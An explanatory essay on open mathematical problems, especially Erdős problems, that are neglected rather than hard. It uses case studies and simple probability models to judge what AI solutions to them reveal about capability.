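# Open Mathematical Problems That Are Neglected Rather Than Hard, and What AI Solutions to Them Show

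## What it means for a problem to be listed as open

An open problem in mathematics is a precisely stated question that mathematicians have not completely answered. Many specialists have tried for years to solve some of these problems and failed, while others remain open because hardly anyone has worked on them. An open problem is neglected if few or no people with the relevant expertise have seriously tried to solve it. A serious attempt means sustained work, not just reading the problem or thinking about it for an afternoon.

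The difference between a hard problem and a neglected one matters when judging AI systems by the mathematics they produce. Since late 2025, AI systems have solved many listed open problems, and the problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős have become what the research group Epoch AI, in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), calls "something of a central benchmark" for mathematical ability. A system that solves a problem fifty number theorists have tried and failed to solve has done something they could not, but a problem nobody has tried may have been open only because nobody had got round to it.

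### Erdős and the database of his problems

Erdős (1913–1996) was a Hungarian mathematician who worked largely in number theory and combinatorics, the study of arranging and counting finite collections of objects. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), he posed thousands of questions in papers and letters. He often offered a prize for a solution, perhaps $10 or $25, but up to thousands of dollars for problems he considered important or difficult. Since his death, a foundation has promised to honour the prizes.

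In early 2023 Thomas Bloom, an English mathematician now at the University of Manchester, began listing these problems for his own use. He had always found it hard to keep track of which had been solved and which had been forgotten. He put the first couple of hundred on a website, the Erdős Problems database, where each problem has a page with its statement, status and references. Bloom expected the list to be a mixture from the start. According to Quanta Magazine, he wondered whether modern methods could clear up the "more obscure problems" and leave a core of interesting, difficult ones.

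The list grew quickly. In April 2024 it held 589 problems, 159 of them solved, according to *You won't remember all my Erdős problems*, a post by escabeche (2024) on the forum MetaFilter. By 31 October 2025 it had 1,105 problems, 685 of them open, according to *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025). Epoch AI reported 1,217 problems for August 2026, 652 of them unsolved. The newest count, for 17 October 2026, is 1,221 problems, with 576 resolved and 645 unresolved. *Erdős problems in the AI era* (Willems, 2026) gives this count in a set of charts built on the database's public data.

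The number of unsolved problems has hardly changed in a year because the list has gained new problems about as fast as old ones were resolved. Willems's monthly figures show that contributors marked 177 listed problems as resolved between September 2025 and October 2026, while Bloom and his helpers added roughly 175 new unsolved ones. The number listed as open therefore depends on cataloguing as well as on mathematics. It is also probably out of date already. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) tracks 68 conjectures that Bloom chose as especially interesting and difficult, and people or machines had solved 17 of them by 29 October, many in a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs that month.

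Bloom explains in the site's FAQ that he does not mean to include everything Erdős ever asked. A problem qualifies if Erdős put it on a published list or offered money for it. Bloom also usually wants it to be interesting on its own, which excludes questions such as whether a long technical lemma can be improved. None of these conditions requires that anyone has worked on the problem.

### Older collections

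Mathematicians kept problem lists long before Bloom's website. The famous ones, David Hilbert's list of 1900 and the Clay Institute's seven Millennium Prize Problems, are short and selective. Epoch AI warns that the phrase "Erdős problem" wrongly suggests that Erdős's problems are similarly uniform.

The Kourovka Notebook is a closer parallel. It is a collection of open problems in group theory, the branch of algebra that studies symmetry. M. I. Kargapolov proposed it in February 1965 at a symposium in Kourovka, a village near Sverdlovsk, and a new issue has appeared every two to four years since. *Unsolved Problems in Group Theory: The Kourovka Notebook* (Khukhro and Mazurov, 2014) reports that the collection has had more than 500 contributors and that mathematicians have solved more than three quarters of the problems in the first issue. That share covers only the oldest problems, which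 mathematicians have had the longest time to solve.

The Notebook contains a few hints about how much attention a problem has received. Problem 1.3 is whether the group ring of a torsion-free group can contain zero divisors, meaning two nonzero elements whose product is zero, and the editors mark it "Well-known problem". In Problem 3.57, P. I. Trofimov asks how certain "group-theoretic numbers", a notion that an earlier entry has to define, are distributed among the natural numbers. Many more people have probably thought about the first question than about the second. Both have the same standing in the Notebook, and a reader who is not a group theorist has little besides such hints to distinguish them.

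Some problems in the Notebook took surprisingly little work to solve. *On Some Problems from the Kourovka Notebook* (2026) presents solutions to eight problems, including one that first appeared in 1969. A follow-up, *On Some More Problems from the Kourovka Notebook* (2026), contains only solutions found with AI assistance, and several of these needed only a finite computer search, an appropriate reference or a short structural argument.

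A smaller collection overlaps with Bloom's. In 2010 students of the mathematician Fan Chung at the University of California, San Diego (UCSD), began a website of Erdős's problems in graph theory as a summer project. The site, *Erdös' Problems on Graphs*, lists 170 problems. According to UCSD's *About this Website*, the aim was to collect some of the most difficult problems in the field. A place on this list is therefore some evidence, though weak, that a problem is hard, while a place on Bloom's broader list is not.

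### What the label "open" means

Formal Conjectures, a Google DeepMind project that translates conjectures into a form computers can check, defines a problem as open if the mathematical community currently accepts no solution to it (*What is this project?*). Nobody can verify this directly, because nobody has read the whole literature.

Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, who wrote the parts on Erdős problems in Bubeck and colleagues' paper, say that "open" on Bloom's site roughly indicates that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and did not find one. The label does not imply that the mathematician, or anyone else, tried to solve the problem.

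Such searches often miss published solutions. As a graduate student, Sawhney spent some time on Problem 490 and recommended it to fellow students as a beautiful problem. He later found that a 1976 paper with the unhelpful title "On a problem of P. Erdős" had solved it. Problem 339 comes from a 100-page paper by Erdős and Ronald Graham with roughly 700 citations, any of which might have contained the answer. GPT-5 Pro was given a screenshot of the problem's page and found the published solution on the first query. Sawhney and Sellke then asked GPT-5 about every problem labeled "open" and located published solutions to ten in all. The solution to Problem 1043 was in a brief side comment in a 1961 paper, and most of the work behind it was in an earlier paper in German.

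Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, mention an odder case, in which an offhand example that Marshall Hall published in 1947 disproves Problem 707, which Erdős posed decades later. Bloom warns visitors, "Do not assume that an 'unsolved' problem is in fact unsolved".

The label has probably become more reliable since then, because Bloom, Terence Tao and others started to post reports of failed literature searches by language models. Sawhney and Sellke call these a "soft certificate" that no solution is in print. But even a better literature search doesn't show how many people have attempted a proof.

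The boundary between open and solved is also partly a convention. Of the 645 unresolved problems in Willems's count, 593 are completely open and 52 have some intermediate status. Eight of those 52 are "decidable", meaning that only a finite computation remains, though it may be far too large to run. Three are independent of ZFC, meaning that the standard axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor refute them. Participants in *Open Erdös Problems Milestone*, a discussion started by Huschenbeth (2026), had to agree on which statuses to count as open. Bloom replied that the status is only a summary, sometimes a "somewhat arbitrary" one, and that for many problems it is a matter of taste when they count as solved.

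Bloom's site lets visitors record that they are working on a problem, or that it looks difficult or tractable. A field reads "None" if no visitor has filled it in. In December 2025 all of these fields read "None" on the page for *Erdős Problem #143*, yet the commentary on the same page describes a partial solution by Koukoulopoulos, Lamzouri and Lichtman.

An AI solution can be autonomous and have a Lean proof even if the question it answers was easy. A Lean proof is written in the language Lean so that a computer can check every step, although Feng and colleagues point out that an expert must still judge whether the formal statement matches the intended question. A solution is autonomous if the AI system came up with the mathematical ideas without human guidance. OpenAI reports in *Model disproves discrete geometry conjecture* that its May 2026 result on Erdős's unit distance problem was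 produced this way.

### Difficulty, attention, importance and age

Four properties of an open problem are easy to confuse. Difficulty is how much skilled effort a solution takes, whether or not anyone has made that effort. Attention is how much effort people have made. Importance is how much a solution would matter to the rest of mathematics, and age is the time since somebody posed the question.

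Age is the easiest of these to find and the most misleading. Tao keeps a public record of AI contributions to Erdős problems, and The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem* reports his caveats. He estimates that the easiest and hardest problems differ in difficulty by "several orders of magnitude", and says mathematicians have never looked closely at many of the easy ones. A problem that stood for 50 years before an AI system solved it may therefore not have received 50 years of effort. For example, Problem 12.15 of the Kourovka Notebook dates from the 1992 issue. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of research problems for testing AI systems, lists a solution from August 2026 and credits an AI system with the key mathematics. The 34-year gap does not establish how many mathematicians seriously attempted the problem, if any did.

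Importance and difficulty are harder to separate, because mathematicians tend to judge them together. Bloom calls Erdős's prizes a reasonable measure of how interesting or difficult Erdős thought a problem was, though he notes that Erdős was not always consistent about the amounts. But a special case can take an expert months and interest almost nobody, and a question that matters to a whole field can have a short answer. Bloom selected for both qualities when he chose the problems for Epoch AI's benchmark from the 652 then open (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026, *FrontierMath Erdős*). He had to rely on his own judgment, because all 652 had the same "open" label.

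The amount of attention a problem has received and its difficulty matter most for interpreting AI results. The table shows the combinations of the two, where "easy" means easy for a suitable expert.

| | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Seriously tried | Someone usually solves it soon. It stays on the list mainly if the solution gets lost or the people who tried lacked the right method. | It stays open, often with a literature of partial results and failed approaches. |
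| Hardly tried | It stays open until someone works on it. | It stays open, and would remain open for some time after people started work. |

Attempts to solve open problems distinguish the easy ones from the hard ones. If nobody has tried them, an easy problem and a hard problem look the same on a list. Each appears as a statement with a date, a source and the word "open", and neither has any partial results.

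Suppose that each serious attempt on a problem independently succeeds with probability *p*. After *n* attempts, the problem is still open with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. After ten attempts, this is about one in a thousand if *p* is one half, and about nine in ten if *p* is one hundredth. Survival through ten attempts is therefore strong evidence that a problem is hard. Real attempts are not independent, since specialists in one field share methods and may all miss the same idea, so ten failures are weaker evidence than the formula implies. If nobody has attempted a problem, it is certain to be open whatever the value of *p*, so its being open is no evidence that it is hard.

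The formula leaves out how long a problem has been open, because time matters only in giving people a chance to attempt it. A list of open problems usually shows the years but not the attempts. A lack of publications doesn't show that a problem is untried, since people may have worked on it, got nowhere and published nothing. To place a problem in the table, we need to know who has tried it, for how long, by what methods and with what partial results. For most listed problems, that record is incomplete.

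## How problems stay open without being seriously tried

Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, describes the Erdős problems as a few prominent problems and a long tail of obscure ones. Many of the problems that AI systems solved early on were in the tail. In the benchmark paper he wrote with Epoch AI, Bloom says that mathematicians had forgotten many of these problems until his website popularised them, and that the solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques.

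Bloom had hoped that modern methods would clear away the tail of easier problems and leave the hard ones, and people made a fair start on this before AI systems were solving Erdős problems. According to Quanta Magazine, 111 problems changed status from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025, or five or six a month. Some of these already had solutions that somebody had only just found or checked, and the count does not separate easy problems from hard ones. Still, people would probably not have cleared so many so quickly if most of the list had been as hard as its best-known problems.

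Erdős posed Problem 1102, a question about sets of square-free integers (those with no repeated prime factor), in 1981. Bloom added a comment section to the site in August 2025, and that October Wouter van Doorn left the first comment on Problem 1102. Van Doorn works in customer support and had nearly completed a master's degree in mathematics a decade earlier. About a month later, in early November, he posted partial progress that he had worked out without AI. Tao thought he had found a flaw but accepted the argument after a quick exchange. According to Epoch AI, many Erdős problems never attracted much attention and proved easy after a modest effort by people or machines.

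### Questions that few people saw

Before Bloom made his list, a mathematician looking for an unsolved Erdős problem had to know which paper to open. The problems were scattered across more than 1,000 papers, and Bloom notes that Erdős also wrote many letters. An institute in Hungary had put scans of many of the papers online, but nobody had collected all the problems in them. Some papers pose a long series of questions; Problem 1043, for instance, first appeared in 1958 with 15 others. A question in the middle of such a series could easily go decades without anyone wanting to work on it. Even after Bloom's website opened, its audience grew slowly until October 2025, when OpenAI publicised ten old solutions that GPT-5 had located.

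Other questions never reach print. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan describe one in Bubeck and colleagues' paper. The question is how many checks an error-correcting code needs if it must avoid certain patterns, the cliques of a graph with *n* vertices (a clique is a group of vertices that are all joined to each other). It came out of a 2015 research project, which did not publish it. By their own account, Guruswami and Gopalan had wondered about it for years but had hardly tried it. They eventually put it to GPT-5 "without really thinking about it ourselves". After several false arguments, GPT-5 produced a correct proof that the code needs at least *n*/2 checks, rounded down. Guruswami and Gopalan then found a construction that uses exactly that many. They soon learned that Noga Alon, a mathematician at Princeton, had posted the same answer nearly three years earlier, with the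 same proof of the lower bound.

A problem can also go untried because it was misstated in print. In January 2026 two hobbyists, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 728, a question about divisibility. Tao pointed out that Erdős had misformulated the problem and that people had reconstructed a version in the intended spirit only in the preceding few months. He thought this helped explain why nobody could find earlier work on it. Although the original problem dates from Erdős's lifetime, other mathematicians had had little time to try the version that GPT-5.2 Pro solved.

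### Answers that nobody connected to the question

Some problems stay listed as open because the people who know the answer have never seen the question. Problem 1089, from 1975, concerns *g*<sub>*d*</sub>(*n*), the number of points in *d*-dimensional space needed to guarantee at least *n* different distances between them. Erdős asked how *g*<sub>*d*</sub>(*n*) grows with the dimension, and whether *g*<sub>*d*</sub>(*n*)/*d*<sup>*n*−1</sup> approaches a limit.

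Other mathematicians approached the same quantity from the opposite direction by asking how many points a set can have if its distances take at most *s* values. For *s* = *n* − 1, that maximum is one less than Erdős's number, so an answer to either question answers both. Eiichi and Etsuko Bannai settled Erdős's question in an offhand remark in a 1981 paper, apparently without knowing that he had asked it. A Gemini-based system that Google DeepMind ran on the open problems in December 2025 found the answer again, and Feng and colleagues found the 1981 remark only later.

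The argument in their paper is short. The strings of *d* + 1 zeros and ones that contain exactly *s* ones can be treated as points in a *d*-dimensional slice of space. The distance between two of them depends only on how many ones they have in common, so it takes at most *s* values. There are "*d* + 1 choose *s*" such strings. In 1983, the Bannais and Dennis Stanton proved that no set in *d*-dimensional space with at most *s* distances has more than "*d* + *s* choose *s*" points. Both numbers grow like *d*<sup>*s*</sup>/*s*!, so the limit exists and equals 1/(*n* − 1)! for every *n* of at least 2.

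Problem 1089 was fairly obscure, but the same thing happened to Problem 707, one of Erdős's favourite conjectures. He conjectured that every finite Sidon set is contained in a perfect difference set. A Sidon set is a set of integers in which no difference between two elements occurs twice. A perfect difference set modulo *v* is a set whose differences give every nonzero remainder on division by *v* exactly once. For example, 1, 2 and 4 form a perfect difference set modulo 7, because their differences leave the remainders 1 to 6 once each. Erdős posed the conjecture in at least 16 papers between 1976 and 1997 and offered $1,000 for a proof or disproof.

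Alexeev and Mixon (2025), in *Forbidden Sidon subsets of perfect difference sets, featuring a human-assisted proof*, disproved the conjecture with the set {1, 2, 4, 8, 13}. While writing the paper, they came across Marshall Hall's 1947 counterexample by accident when looking for support for a different conjecture. Hall had stated that the set {−8, −6, 0, 1, 4} cannot be extended in this way. His paper had appeared in a famous journal, and Richard Guy's book *Unsolved Problems in Number Theory* cites it two sentences before stating Erdős's conjecture. Alexeev and Mixon had searched the literature beforehand and missed it, and no language model could find Hall's result even when they insisted that it existed. The oversight seemed so unlikely to them that they had ChatGPT write a Lean proof of both counterexamples, in case Hall had made a mistake.

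It is hard to say how much serious work Problem 707 had received. Many people must have seen it, because it carried a prize and was posed repeatedly. But Alexeev and Mixon disprove the version Erdős attached the prize to, which involves a prime number, using only the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 and an elementary argument of about a page. Either few people had tried to disprove the conjecture or those who tried missed a short argument.

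Erdős lost track of at least one of his own answers. Problem 333 comes from his 1980 work with Graham, but it follows immediately from a theorem that he and Donald Newman published in 1977. On Christmas morning in 2025, Barreto posted an AI proof of it, which he believed was the first fully autonomous solution of an Erdős problem. Within hours, another user pointed to the 1977 paper. A similar oversight occurred on Bloom's site. Part of Problem 935 is almost identical to a question in Problem 367, and van Doorn had posted the key construction on the page for Problem 367 two weeks before Google DeepMind's system found it again for Problem 935.

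*From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, counts 24 problems in Tao's public record that an AI system solved with little human involvement and for which somebody later found comparable literature. Some of that literature may prove similar results without solving the problem itself, and the count leaves out any earlier solutions that nobody has found yet.

### Tools from another field

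People who read a problem may not know the mathematics that solves it. This was likely true of Erdős's problems from the start, because he kept to a few fields. Vjekoslav Kovač's slides *The problem solving legacy of Paul Erdos* quote the number theorist Melvyn Nathanson, who wrote in 1996 that Erdős concentrated all his life on the subjects he had learned as a boy, such as elementary and analytic number theory, graph theory and classical analysis. Nathanson found it "extraordinary to think of the parts of mathematics he never learned". Erdős's questions use the language of the fields he knew, and the people who read them mostly work in those fields.

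A small difference in language was enough to hide the answer to Problem 515, from 1961. The problem is whether, for every function *f* of a complex variable that is differentiable everywhere and is not a polynomial, there is a path to infinity along which the integral of |*f*|<sup>−λ</sup> is finite for every positive λ. A 1984 paper answers this, but it is about integrals of *e*<sup>−*F*</sup>, where *F* is any subharmonic function, meaning that its value at the centre of a circle is never more than its average around the circle. The logarithm of |*f*| is subharmonic, so setting *F* = λ log|*f*| gives Erdős's integral as a special case. The paper mentions neither Erdős nor his problem. A search for the integral in Problem 515 would not have found it, and a reader who did open it would still have had to check that its definition allows for points where *f* is zero and the logarithm is infinite.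 GPT-5 found the paper in 2025, and later found a 256-page survey from 2018 that notes the connection on page 27.

Even experts can find it hard to tell a difficult problem from an unfamiliar one. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist who contributed to Bubeck and colleagues' paper, says that he may find a problem difficult only because he does not know the tricks of its area, while someone with the right expertise would find it easy. During one of his own projects, he needed to know whether a set of functions was compact, which would guarantee convergent subsequences. GPT-5 proved that it was in 22 seconds, using the Kolmogorov–Riesz lemma, which he had never heard of. He thinks this saved him one to three hours. Gowers would have found a way eventually, but someone with only a passing interest in the question might have given up.

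Bloom blames the "extreme specialisation of mathematics" for such gaps. In a commentary for Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, he says that mathematics has grown unevenly, leaving many holes between well-understood areas, and that AI has proved very good at making the connections that fill them. One of his examples is the unit distance problem, which was not neglected. Its solution applied deep results from class field theory, a branch of algebraic number theory, to combinatorics. Evidently, one group of experts can work on a problem extensively while the group whose methods it needs gives it little attention.

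### Little reward for a solution

Mathematicians also leave problems alone because solving them would earn little recognition. According to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, solutions to the more obscure Erdős problems often go unnoticed, are rarely worth submitting to a journal, and are rarely cited in later papers. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, says that most Erdős problems are individual questions whose solutions need not have any broader implications.

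Erdős's prizes do not make up for this. Most of his problems carry no prize, and the foundation that now pays the prizes requires the solution to be published in a reputable journal first. Someone who solves a $25 problem with an argument too slight for a journal would not get the $25.

Feng and colleagues think that the right expert could easily have solved nearly all the problems their system answered, but that experts have limited time. An expert who could settle a minor problem in a week could instead spend that week on a result the rest of the field is waiting for. Feng and colleagues also find it plausible that people had already discovered all the AI solutions that still seem new, perhaps as special cases of general theorems, and had not published them because they seemed unimportant. This is a guess and hard to check, but Problem 659 fits it fairly well. The problem asks for a set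 of points with few distinct distances overall but at least three among any four points. Adam Sheffer described essentially the right construction in a 2014 blog post, crediting it to himself and Ben Lund. The post did not try to settle the whole problem and left out one arrangement of four points, and Bloom's site still listed the problem as open in December 2025.

A problem that looks easy can also put people off, because they think somebody has probably already solved it. Sawhney told Scientific American that Problem 339 and several others looked "too approachable" to be open. He had usually searched Google for such problems until he found a reference. Searching first is sensible, but if the search fails, the problem is still untried.

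AI has given mathematicians another reason not to work on these problems. Alon, who estimates that he has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, no longer works on them. He told Quanta Magazine that he sees "no point anymore" now that AI can solve them. If others feel the same way, mathematicians will put less effort into the remaining problems, however hard they are.

### A reputation for hardness

Mathematicians don't publish their decisions not to work on a problem, so it is difficult to document how often a reputation for hardness keeps them away. In a first-person account in Kovač's slides, the writer usually plays around with an Erdős problem for a while, sees why it is difficult, gives up and does something else. This falls short of a serious attempt, but it may be enough to confirm the problem's reputation. But Bloom says that mathematicians have misjudged the difficulty of problems many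 times, and have often discovered this only when somebody found a surprisingly simple proof.

The effect is easier to observe in AI models, because a user can give a model the same problem with and without saying that it is open. When Barreto and Price began giving GPT-5.2 batches of Erdős problems in December 2025, they noticed that it made little progress if they told it that nobody knew the answer. They learned to word the prompt differently, which Barreto describes as "gaslighting it into thinking the problem is easier than it actually is".

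In *FrontierMath*, Epoch AI reports testing GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think on open problems that professional mathematicians had tried and failed to solve. The models could generally solve "warm-up" versions with known solutions, so they had understood the task. On the open versions, they sometimes kept to numerical optimisation when the problem probably required a new concept, and at other times they would "recognize the problem as open and simply give up".

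Neither report is a controlled experiment. Barreto and Price did not publish success rates for the two kinds of prompt, and Epoch AI's problems were hard enough that giving up may have been reasonable. Newer models also persist for much longer. In Epoch AI's tests of September 2026, GPT-6 Astra worked for 15 and 16 hours on the two open problems it solved within the standard budget. But the earlier models' behaviour still illustrates how the word "open" can mislead, because GPT-5.2 gave up more readily on problems with that label, even though some of them were well within its ability.

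### Problem 397, an olympiad question on the open list

Problem 397 is about the central binomial coefficients. The coefficient *C*(*m*) is the number of ways to choose *m* objects from 2*m*, so *C*(1) = 2, *C*(2) = 6, *C*(3) = 20 and *C*(4) = 70. Erdős and Graham asked in 1980 whether there are only finitely many ways for a product of these numbers to equal another such product, if no value of *m* occurs twice. There are infinitely many, and the proof needs only school algebra.

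It begins with the ratio of two neighbouring coefficients, *C*(*x*)/*C*(*x* − 1) = 2(2*x* − 1)/*x*. Applying this a few times gives, for any whole number *k* of at least 3,

*C*(*k*) · *C*(2*k* − 2) / [*C*(*k* − 1) · *C*(2*k*)] = (2*k* − 1)² / [(4*k* − 1)(4*k* − 3)].

The two products on the left are not equal, but one more pair of neighbours can correct the difference. If *N* = 2(2*k* − 1)², the same formula gives

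*C*(*N*) / *C*(*N* − 1) = (4*k* − 1)(4*k* − 3) / (2*k* − 1)².

This is the first fraction upside down, so the two cancel and

*C*(*k*) · *C*(2*k* − 2) · *C*(*N*) = *C*(*k* − 1) · *C*(2*k*) · *C*(*N* − 1).

Every *k* ≥ 3 gives a different solution. For *k* = 3, the solution is *C*(3) · *C*(4) · *C*(50) = *C*(2) · *C*(6) · *C*(49).

Google DeepMind's system found this identity in December 2025, and a user named Somani found it independently with ChatGPT soon afterwards. The result was typical of what AI systems could then do without help. Tao wrote in January 2026 that the completely autonomous solutions to Erdős problems were short and largely followed a standard technique, and that people had later found very similar results in the literature for many of them.

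Erdős Problem 397 is nearly identical to Problem 3 from the first day of China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. One poster on a maths problem forum had called the competition problem "too easy". The students who solved it in the exam had no reason to know that it was an Erdős problem, and the database kept listing it as open until someone made the connection.

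Problem 397 had received some attention from professionals, however. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 397*, the page for the problem in the Formal Conjectures project, notes that somebody had already asked about it on MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for research mathematicians. Noam Elkies, a number theorist at Harvard, replied with a different construction that also produces solutions. Bloom believes it can produce infinitely many, which would settle the problem, but the page says this is not yet clear.

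## How neglect distorts what a solved problem says about ability

Problem 397 was also an exam question for school students, so solving it is weaker evidence of an AI system's ability than solving a problem on which several experts have failed. A simple probability model gives an idea of how much weaker, but it rests on assumptions that real problems often don't meet.

### Learning from failed attempts

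If a serious attempt at a problem succeeds with probability *p*, the problem remains unsolved after *n* independent attempts with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, so each failure is a reason to think that *p* is low. Bayes' theorem gives the size of this effect by multiplying the share of problems at each level of *p* by the chance that such a problem remains unsolved, then rescaling the results to add up to 100%.

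This example uses invented numbers. A list contains equal numbers of easy (*p* = 0.5), medium (*p* = 0.1) and hard (*p* = 0.001) problems. Five people independently attempt every problem, and the ones they solved then come off the list.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the list before any attempts | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Chance of surviving five attempts | 3.1% | 59.0% | 99.5% |
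| Share of the list after five failures | 1.9% | 36.5% | 61.5% |

Almost all the easy problems have been solved. A first attempt on a random problem from the original list had a 20% chance of success, but a sixth attempt on a random problem still unsolved after five attempts has a chance of less than 5%. If nobody had tried the problems, a third of the list would still be easy.

### From a solved problem to the system that solved it

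Suppose an AI system is either strong or weak, and we don't know which. A strong system solves 90% of easy problems and 50% of medium ones. A weak system solves 60% of easy problems and 5% of medium ones. Neither solves any hard problems. We pick one problem at random, and the system solves it.

If nobody had tried the problems on the list before, a strong system had a 46.7% chance of solving the one it was given and a weak system had a 21.7% chance, so the strong system was about 2.2 times as likely to solve it. If five people had already failed on every problem, the chances were 20.0% and 3.0%, and the strong system was about 6.7 times as likely to solve it. Someone who initially thought the system was equally likely to be strong or weak should, after seeing the solution, be 68% confident that it is strong if the problems were untried, and 87% confident if five people had failed on each.

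The difference arises because easy problems are a poor test of the two systems. A strong system is only one and a half times as likely as a weak one to solve an easy problem, but ten times as likely to solve a medium one. On the untried list, 64% of the problems that a strong system solves are easy, compared with 92% for a weak system. Five failed attempts remove most of the easy problems, so a problem that a system then solves is probably medium. After ten failed attempts, a strong system is 9.7 times as likely as a weak one to solve a problem, close to the maximum of ten times.

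A system's failures are also evidence, but in this example they are less informative when people have failed too. Failing on a random untried problem favours "weak" by about 1.5 to 1. On the list with five failures, the ratio is only 1.2 to 1, because most of the remaining problems are beyond both systems.

### Difficulty on a continuous scale

Real problems vary in difficulty more finely than three grades allow. A Beta distribution is a convenient way to let *p* take any value between 0 and 1. Its density is proportional to *p*<sup>*a*−1</sup>(1 − *p*)<sup>*b*−1</sup>, where the positive numbers *a* and *b* determine its shape, and its average is *a*/(*a* + *b*). *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) uses this distribution to describe how difficulty varies among tasks that language models attempt repeatedly. The resulting curves fit well with how the share of solved tasks grows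 with the number of attempts.

The Beta distribution makes the effect of failures easy to calculate. After *n* failures, Bayes' theorem multiplies the density by (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which gives *p*<sup>*a*−1</sup>(1 − *p*)<sup>*b*+*n*−1</sup>. This is another Beta distribution, with *b* + *n* in place of *b*, so the expected value of *p* is now

*a* / (*a* + *b* + *n*).

If *a* = *b* = 1, every value of *p* is equally likely at the start, and its expected value is 1/2. This falls to 1/7 after five failures and 1/12 after ten.

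The sum *a* + *b* acts like the number of attempts a person has already taken into account. For example, two people might both expect *p* to be 0.2. If one has little to go on and uses *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.8, five failures reduce the estimate to 0.03. If the other has firm reasons and uses *a* = 20 and *b* = 80, the same failures reduce it only to 0.19. An expert with good grounds for thinking a problem easy should therefore not change this view much after a few failures.

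In an essay on problems of unknown difficulty, Cotton-Barratt reaches a similar formula from a different starting point. Cotton-Barratt treats difficulty as a fixed but unknown amount of effort, *D*, and assumes that people solve the problem once they have spent that much. If even the order of magnitude of *D* is unknown, we can model it with a Pareto distribution, which has a long tail of very large values. After *z* units of effort without success, the chance that one more unit succeeds is then α/*z*, where the constant α depends on how thick the tail is. By this rule, an extra week of work is ten times as likely to solve a problem after one year of unsuccessful work as after ten years.

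The formula would require dividing by zero for a problem that no one has worked on, so people need some other idea of how hard the problem is before they can estimate anything. Cotton-Barratt also points out that the Pareto distribution assumes every problem has a solution, whereas some turn out to be impossible.

### Five failures may count as one

All these calculations treat failed attempts as independent once *p* is fixed, although specialists tend to share methods. In the extreme case, all five people in the example tried the same method and one failure guaranteed the rest, so the five failures count as one. Easy problems then still make up 21% of the list, and a solution by an AI system favours "strong" by only 2.6 to 1. If the five had tried two unrelated methods between them, the ratio would be 3.3 to 1.

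A problem that many people have attempted in the same way can be almost as poor a test of ability as a neglected one. The failed attempts on the unit distance problem, for instance, were good evidence that the usual methods would not work, but much weaker evidence about the algebraic number theory used in its solution.

Software engineers have studied the same assumption. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and a majority vote among the versions is supposed to cancel out individual mistakes. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested in 1986 whether separately written programs fail independently, and found that the mistakes were correlated. Different people's programs sometimes contained the same mistake, as *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) recounts. Mathematicians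 in one field learn from each other much more than these programmers were supposed to, so their failures are probably correlated too, though it is hard to say how strongly.

A failure can also be ambiguous evidence. In *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, Wu (2026) models a person who thinks up approaches to a problem and divides limited effort among them. Each approach is either valid or flawed. A flawed approach never works, while a valid one works after a random time, which is shorter on average if the problem is easy. A person who has not yet succeeded cannot tell whether the approach is flawed or needs more time because the problem is hard.

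Wu proves that the best strategy is to alternate between trying new approaches and returning to abandoned ones. When new approaches fail too, the problem looks harder, so the failure of an old approach is weaker evidence that it was flawed. If the difficulty were known from the start, there would never be a reason to go back. A short failed attempt at an open problem therefore does not rule out the method. An AI system that succeeds with a method people had abandoned may simply have pursued it for longer.

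### Hard for people and hard for AI

The example also assumes that problems hard for people are hard for AI systems. Epoch AI's benchmark of 68 conjectures offers some evidence on this, because Bloom chose them all for seeming difficult and interesting. Epoch AI gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra repeated attempts at most of them. The system solved Problem 74 in all six attempts, Problem 126 in all four, Problem 1 in two of four, and Problems 548 and 571 in one of three each. All 172 of its attempts on 56 of the other conjectures failed.

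If every attempt had the same chance of success, about 7%, six successes in six attempts on a given problem would happen about once in seven million. The attempts varied in budget and set-up, but this is unlikely to account for such a large difference. Problems that looked similarly difficult to an expert evidently differed greatly in difficulty for the AI system. Its attempts were also not independent. On a first inspection, Epoch AI judged that the two solutions to Problem 1 were essentially the same and that the six solutions to Problem 74 used three distinct arguments.

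Problem 1, which dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18, was probably the oldest Erdős problem still open. It concerns sets of *n* positive whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum. The powers of two, 1, 2, 4, …, 2<sup>*n*−1</sup>, form such a set. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in any such set is at least some fixed multiple of 2<sup>*n*</sup>. He and Moser proved a weaker bound, with 2<sup>*n*</sup>/√*n* in place of 2<sup>*n*</sup>, and Bohman constructed sets whose largest number is about 0.22 × 2<sup>*n*</sup>. GPT-6 Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that 0.22 can be replaced by any positive number, however small, but it failed on 63 other conjectures in the benchmark.

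If an AI system's success were unrelated to how hard a problem is for people, earlier failures by people would not help distinguish strong systems from weak ones. In the example, the ratio would be 2.2 to 1 on both lists. The truth is probably in between, since people and AI systems use much of the same mathematics.

One reason for the mismatch is that AI systems can draw on knowledge from nearly every field. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), the mathematician Javier Gómez-Serrano says that an expert in the relevant area might have matched any one of the results he and his colleagues obtained with AI in 2025, given a few months' work. His team got comparable results in a day or two, in many fields where they were not experts. A problem that would take a specialist months is hard by the usual standard, but solving it with AI may take less skill and persistence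 than those months suggest.

### Announced successes and unreported failures

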